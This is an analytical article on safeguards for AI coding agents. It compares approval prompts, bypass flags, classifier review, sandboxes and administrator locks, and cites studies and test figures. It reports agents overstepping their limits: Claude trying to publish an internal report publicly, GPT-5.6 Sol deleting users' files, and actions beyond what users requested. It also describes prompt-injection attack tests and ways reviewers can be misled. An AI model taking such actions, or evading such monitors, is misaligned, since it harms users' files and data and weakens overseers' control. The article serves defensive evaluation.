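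The harm from skipping the prompts depends on how often an agent attempts something dangerous, and for attacks that varies enormously between models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, with ten attempts at each. In Claude Code's bypass mode, with no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average, or about once in 1,100 attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode, they succeeded 19.03% of the time. The test left out protections built into both companies' own browser extensions, and it covered only deliberate attacks, not agents' own mistakes. Despite the difference between models, both products put the word "dangerously" on a flag that removes the prompts, whichever model a developer runs.

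### When people catch more

Human reviewers look much better in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some are threats. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which covers over 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, so players had good reason to be suspicious, but they also blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command that deletes old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A developer who refused that much ordinary work would soon look for a way to turn the prompts off. The game's creator says that it isn't an academic study and that real threats are much rarer. Anthropic's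 testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones, so their rate of threats was closer to that of normal work.

In Yan's 2026 study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without software backgrounds did almost as well as the players. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

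One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model approved eight necessary actions and passed the remaining ten actions to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Group | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
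|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model review with prompts | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Set their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The third group did worst, mostly because its members put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. These included 56 actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them. People in all three groups reported a high level of control, so people's sense of control over an agent is a poor guide to how much they are stopping.

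Yan can't say why the third group approved so much. Its members saw prompts only when their own rules required approval, and the researchers added people to the group after random assignment had ended. The original sample gave a similar result, though.

All three groups caught a much larger share than Anthropic's testers, but their tasks were easier. Each prompt described in plain language what would happen, nobody answered more than 18 prompts, and over a third of the assistant's actions were out of bounds. Some of the unrequested actions also weren't dangerous. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

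By these figures, prompts could stop 600 or more of 1,000 bad actions, rather than 136, if they were few and clear and people expected trouble. A coding agent's prompts are usually numerous and terse, and nearly always concern harmless actions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where a 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the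 lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 harmful sessions. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, many for trivial reasons, 2.4% would be 72. Auto mode would then have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, the percentages would be a fair way to compare them.

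Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone about to change a production database might switch to manual approval because the job is risky, and any harm in that session would then make the prompts look less protective. In some manual sessions, a broad allow rule may have approved the harmful command without a prompt.

Anthropic gives no figure for bypass mode, so nobody outside the company can tell whether flagged sessions without any review contained more serious harm than those with prompts. This is the most important comparison for a danger label.

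### Fisher's case for the flag

If prompts stop so little, a developer might be safer without them, provided something better replaces them. Jim Fisher, a founding engineer at the software company Granola, argues this about Claude Code in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*. In the typical session he describes, Claude asks to write a script, then asks to run it. The script has a bug, so Claude edits it and asks to run it again. Each request looks safe, and soon the user approves the next one because the last ten were fine. At that point, Fisher writes, he is effectively in bypass mode, "except I have to sit at the keyboard to skip the permissions".

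Fisher would instead restrict agents the way companies already restrict employees. An employee gets an account, and each service checks whether that account may read a certain file or change a certain record. Nobody reads the scripts the employee writes on their own machine. The checks still work if the employee makes a mistake, turns against the company or loses their laptop, and they don't depend on anyone staying alert. An agent would likewise get its own limited credentials and could run anything with them.

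Fisher then imagines two colleagues, Bob, who uses Claude with prompts, and Alice, who uses `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. He expects Bob to cause a production incident first. Bob's reluctance to use the flag suggests that his machine holds passwords he doesn't trust Claude with, so he relies on himself to check every action, and eventually he will slip. Alice has given up the prompts, so she has had to limit what the agent can reach.

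The experiment supports the first half of this argument, since testers who had answered 50 prompts let about 95% of dangerous commands through. The second half is incomplete because limited credentials protect databases and other services but don't stop an agent from deleting files on the laptop where it runs. To prevent that, Alice also needs a sandbox, a container or a separate machine. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that prompts and isolation are separate layers, so a developer can have both or neither.

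### Careful reviewers, useful prompts and open machines

Some developers review much better than average. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether testers were equally inattentive or some were much more careful than others. If one tester in five would catch 60% of such commands and the rest would catch 2%, the average would still be 13.6%. A developer who takes the word "dangerously" seriously may well belong to the careful fifth, and if the label kept that person from skipping the prompts, they would catch 600 of every 1,000 dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, when it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In August it still advised developers to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems.

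Identifying these people is harder. Self-reports aren't a reliable sign, since nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but only one in seven testers refused the dangerous command. Careful reading of code isn't a reliable sign either. Wu and colleagues found that most developers who review an agent's code closely often approve some type of action without reviewing it closely.

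A prompt can be useful even when the user approves it. It shows what the agent is about to do, so someone who sees three requests in a row about the wrong folder can step in even if none of the commands is dangerous. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Developers can follow an agent's work without prompts, and 67.0% check its reasoning or logs, but a prompt makes the agent wait until they have had a chance to look. For some people, the prompt may be the only time they see an action, because only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

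In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that most approval prompts in products on the market show only the raw command on a single line, a design they rank among the least informative. A better description elsewhere on the screen may not help. In the browser game, the command players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved even though the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

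The most serious objection to Fisher's argument is that many people who use the flag are not like Alice. Suppose that restricting an agent's access makes 80% of its dangerous commands harmless, an invented figure, and that people refuse 13.6% of such commands when asked. Of 1,000 dangerous commands, these would do harm:

| | Open machine | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 1,000 | 200 |
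| Prompts | 864 (Bob) | 173 |

Fisher is right that Alice, at 200, is much safer than Bob. But nearly all of her advantage comes from the restricted access, and adding prompts would make her slightly safer. A developer who reads Fisher's title, turns on the flag and changes nothing else goes from 864 to 1,000.

On these figures, bypass users as a group would do less harm than Bob if as few as 17% of them restricted the agent's access. But people who keep the prompts can restrict access too. If half of them did, about 60% of bypass users would have to do the same for the two groups to be equally safe. Nobody has published the actual share for either group. Fisher's argument therefore depends on his claim that the flag "forces you" to set proper limits. Nothing in Claude Code makes an ordinary user set them before turning the prompts off, and nothing in Codex did either, as the July deletions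 showed.

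## Which designs reduce risky use, with or without a danger label?

With a danger label, a developer still has to choose between answering every prompt and seeing almost none. People catch few dangerous commands when they answer prompts, so a tool maker can often protect them better by adding a third option or removing the riskiest one than by giving the risky option a more frightening name. Five designs try to do this, and they differ in whether they reduce how many people use the risky option, limit the harm it can do, or let someone else see who uses it.

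| Design | Fewer people use the risky option? | Less harm per use? | Visible to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier review | Probably, but there is no published count | Not for people who stay in bypass mode | Partly, since transcripts show denials |
| Sandbox | Perhaps, because it leaves fewer prompts to escape | Yes | Only with separate logs |
| Narrow or expiring permissions | Yes, for broad allow rules | Yes | No |
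| Administrator lock | Yes, on managed accounts | Yes, if a sandbox stays on | Only with separate logs |
| Expert review before code compiles | Yes | Yes, because reviewers can require changes | Yes, on a central list |

### A reviewer in place of the user

Classifier review offers much of the freedom of bypass mode but keeps a check on the agent. In Claude Code's version, auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project's code without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons at more length and decides. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the run if it is scripted.

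The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. But without this context, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, or made it up.

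Anthropic says that when a report failed to upload to an internal drive at its own offices, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data:

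| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 but let more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted the additional misses because frequent blocks would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is meant to remove. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but inferred broader permission than the user's words gave. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

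With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks may be mistakes. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, it would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once, but they make the number of denials a poor measure of how much good the classifier does. At this error rate, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful denial. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session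 transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but Gusto could have seen the same figure if every denial had been a mistake.

OpenAI's version reviews only actions that Codex can't perform inside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3% of artificial attacks that used hidden instructions to run code or steal data. The approval rate means little on its own, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The 90.3% looks better than Anthropic's result on real overreach, but artificial cases may be easier to catch. Anthropic's classifier missed real overreach three times as often as artificial leaks, though the two sets also covered different behavior.

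Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run attack tests that included both products' reviewers. Auto-review cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19.03% to 5.83%, although OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the result. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed. This is only weak evidence that Claude's classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded just 0.09% of the time without it. If that average covers the same three models, only about two of the 2,160 attempts would have succeeded without the classifier.

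Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a harder test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

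### Changing the default

Many developers never choose a permission mode. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, those developers got classifier review without reading a warning or changing a setting. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra text the classifier processes, so the safer mode no longer costs them more.

Under the new default, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old one, according to Vorwerck. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes for review. Auto mode may not have caused that difference, because busy developers may have been quicker to adopt it.

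Cursor has moved in the same direction. *Auto-review Run Mode*, the announcement for version 3.6, presents classifier review as a mode users can choose in the settings and doesn't mention a new default. But Cursor also removed Ask Every Time for new users, which changed how much effort each choice takes, since they now need an empty allowlist to approve every action themselves.

A default has less influence on people who have already chosen bypass mode, because Anthropic left their setting in place unless they agreed to switch. Some have switched anyway. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, wanted the pace of bypass mode without the risk of a bad or malicious instruction getting through, and told Vorwerck that auto mode was "the better choice than bypass permissions". A more frightening flag wouldn't have given him that alternative. But Anthropic picked Kunsman for a promotional article, and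 it hasn't published how many bypass users have switched.

### A sandbox that leaves less to ask about

In the snapshot of Codex use that Trębacz and colleagues published, most of the reduction in approval requests came from the sandbox, before any model reviewed anything:

| Setup | Times the user must decide, per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Approval for every action (hypothetical) | 10,000 |
| Sandbox with manual approval | 720 |
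| Sandbox with Auto-review | 3 |

The first row overstates the starting point, since hardly any tools ask for permission before reading a file. Auto-review refused seven of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask in the other three. The researchers warn that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

A sandbox also limits harm when nobody is paying attention. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company restricts network access, which Willison considers the hard part of sandboxing. Codex can reach a list of expected sites, is blocked from certain others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of the live web.

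Those lists need maintenance. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

The protection also depends on how the sandbox handles locations whose permissions it can't determine. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, Codex on Linux and Windows used to let the agent reach some of these locations, but a 2026 release made the sandbox block them. Users didn't have to do anything or even know about the change.

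### Permissions that cover less or expire

When a developer enters auto mode, Claude Code also sets aside broad rules that allow any shell command, any program in a language such as Python, or any script run through a package manager. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

Of the five designs, this one targets displacement most directly. A developer who writes `Bash(python:*)` to avoid the prompts is still subject to review.

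But Claude Code doesn't delete the rules, and they apply again as soon as the developer leaves auto mode. This can undermine Anthropic's advice to review actions personally when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Someone who switches to Manual mode to be careful, but has forgotten an old rule for Python, gets no review of Python commands and would have been safer running them in auto mode.

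OpenAI's internal rules give Codex narrower permissions. They let it view and list proposed code changes and read the status and logs of running services without asking, but they don't let it modify those changes or services. When Codex asks to do something else, an employee can approve it once or for the rest of the session. Claude Code's "don't ask again" rules for shell commands, by contrast, remain in effect after the session ends.

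If permissions expire after each session, a developer who approves five kinds of command in each of four daily sessions answers 20 prompts a day, whereas permanent rules would require five answers in total. More prompts lead to more habituation, so short-lived permissions probably work best where a sandbox has already removed most of the prompts. None of these companies has reported testing whether expiry reduces harm.

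### Administrator locks

Administrators can also remove the choice. OpenAI's internal settings for Codex permit only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, and employees can't override them. The example in OpenAI's guide to managed configuration also blocks the policy of never asking for approval. That block covers the `--yolo` flag, whether a developer types this joking name or the flag's frightening one.

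OpenAI added a more selective lock on August 7, 2026. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one engineer's contributions to Codex, reproduces the description of the change. Administrators can list models that must always run with Auto-review. If someone starts one of them in Full Access, Codex puts the session in `workspace-write` instead and rejects later attempts to loosen the settings. The change came weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files in Full Access mode, although the description doesn't mention those cases. Locking by model makes sense because models differ so much in how often they act dangerously.

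Anthropic lets administrators set a default mode for a whole organization or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

Locking a setting centrally works only if the tool receives the rule. Codex saves a copy of an organization's centrally managed rules, but if it has no valid copy and can't fetch a new one, it runs without them. OpenAI evidently preferred that to leaving developers unable to work during an outage.

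Tool makers have also removed cautious options. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, OpenAI retired `untrusted`, Codex's most cautious approval policy, on August 20. Configurations that still request it fail with an error. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* lists the remaining options: `on-request`, `never`, and `granular`, which lets a developer choose which kinds of approval prompt to keep and automatically refuses the rest. Developers can still write rules to require approval for particular commands inside the sandbox, but that takes more work than choosing a policy.

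### Code that won't compile without approval

Google applied a stricter version of this idea to cross-site scripting, the attack that React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` warns about. In 2021, Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, described how the company's compilers reject risky browser functions outright. Both of these lines add HTML to a page:

```ts
document.write(html);                                  // rejected
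safeDocumentWrite(document, SafeHtml.sanitize(html));  // accepted
```

The compiler doesn't check whether the first line is safe in context. The second line compiles because its function accepts only values of type `SafeHtml`. Ordinary code can create such a value in three ways: from text the programmer typed into the program, from a sanitizer that removes anything that could run, or from a template that handles outside text safely. When the compiler rejects a line, it suggests a replacement if it can.

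If none of these ways works, the programmer asks for an exemption. A security expert checks that the safe functions can't do the job, may ask for changes, and then adds the file to a central list that the compilers check. The compilers also reject `innerHTML`, an unlabeled property that React developers can use to avoid the labeled one, so Google blocks both routes without naming anything "dangerous".

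Outside researchers reported 10 cross-site scripting bugs of this kind in one busy Google product in the year before its team adopted the system, two during the year of adoption, and one in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, a split as uneven as 10 to 1 between the years before and after would happen only about 1% of the time. But this was a single product with no comparison group. It may have had an unusually bad year before adoption, or researchers may have spent less time on it afterward.

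The company-wide pattern is more persuasive. After the checks began in early 2018, this kind of bug made up a shrinking share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported to Google. A growing share of these bugs came from old code that Google had exempted from the checks, even though the amount of exempted code was falling. Other security measures could explain the overall decline, but most would have protected the old code too.

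The system needed little human review. Google received fewer than eight exemption requests a week between October 2018 and February 2019, while programmers submitted about 10,000 changes a week involving JavaScript. Many of those requests came from a campaign to clean up old code. Security reviews later stayed below 0.1% of JavaScript changes, and by the end of 2020 fewer than 1% of Google's million-plus JavaScript files had an exemption. The safe functions covered nearly every need, unlike the safe layer of Python's `cryptography` library.

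Determined programmers can still write risky code that the compiler doesn't catch. Wang and colleagues consider this a minor problem because such code looks odd and reviewers notice it. Their reasoning depends on conditions at Google, where a colleague must review every change and everyone builds from the same code with the same tools. A developer running an agent alone on a laptop has no colleagues who must approve a command and no security team to ask for an exemption.

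### Trusting the reviewer too much

Classifier review could make people careless if they assume the classifier will catch everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee, and they don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and it doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

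For an inattentive user, only a large increase in carelessness would cancel auto mode's benefit. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 17% of real overreach. If those rates held in ordinary work, an agent would have to attempt about five times as many dangerous actions in auto mode for as many to get through as with manual approval. A careful user who would have caught 90% of dangerous actions would be worse off in auto mode even if the agent attempted no more of them.

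Some users seem to know when to take over. When his work touches production systems, Kunsman switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. But Vorwerck interviewed enthusiasts, and no published study seems to have measured how closely ordinary users watch an agent once a classifier is reviewing it.

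### When people work around a restriction

Developers still need a way to do their work with fewer interruptions after a risky option is removed. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode existed, Zhou began building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. This was safer than skipping the prompts because an engineer with time and skill built it with the company's concerns in mind. A developer in a hurry might instead use a personal account or a different agent that the administrator doesn't control. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey already used at least two agents.

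Classifiers can create the same pressure. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A developer who needs such an action must run the command personally or leave auto mode, possibly for bypass mode. Codex users can instead override a denial, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer takes the override into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

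A restriction could backfire if it pushes developers toward a riskier option. OpenAI removed the flag `--full-auto` from scripted Codex runs. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, many scripts used this flag, which skipped approval but kept the sandbox on. Those scripts now stop with an error. A developer can fix one with `--sandbox workspace-write`, which keeps the sandbox, or with the much shorter `--yolo`, which removes it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published which fix developers chose.
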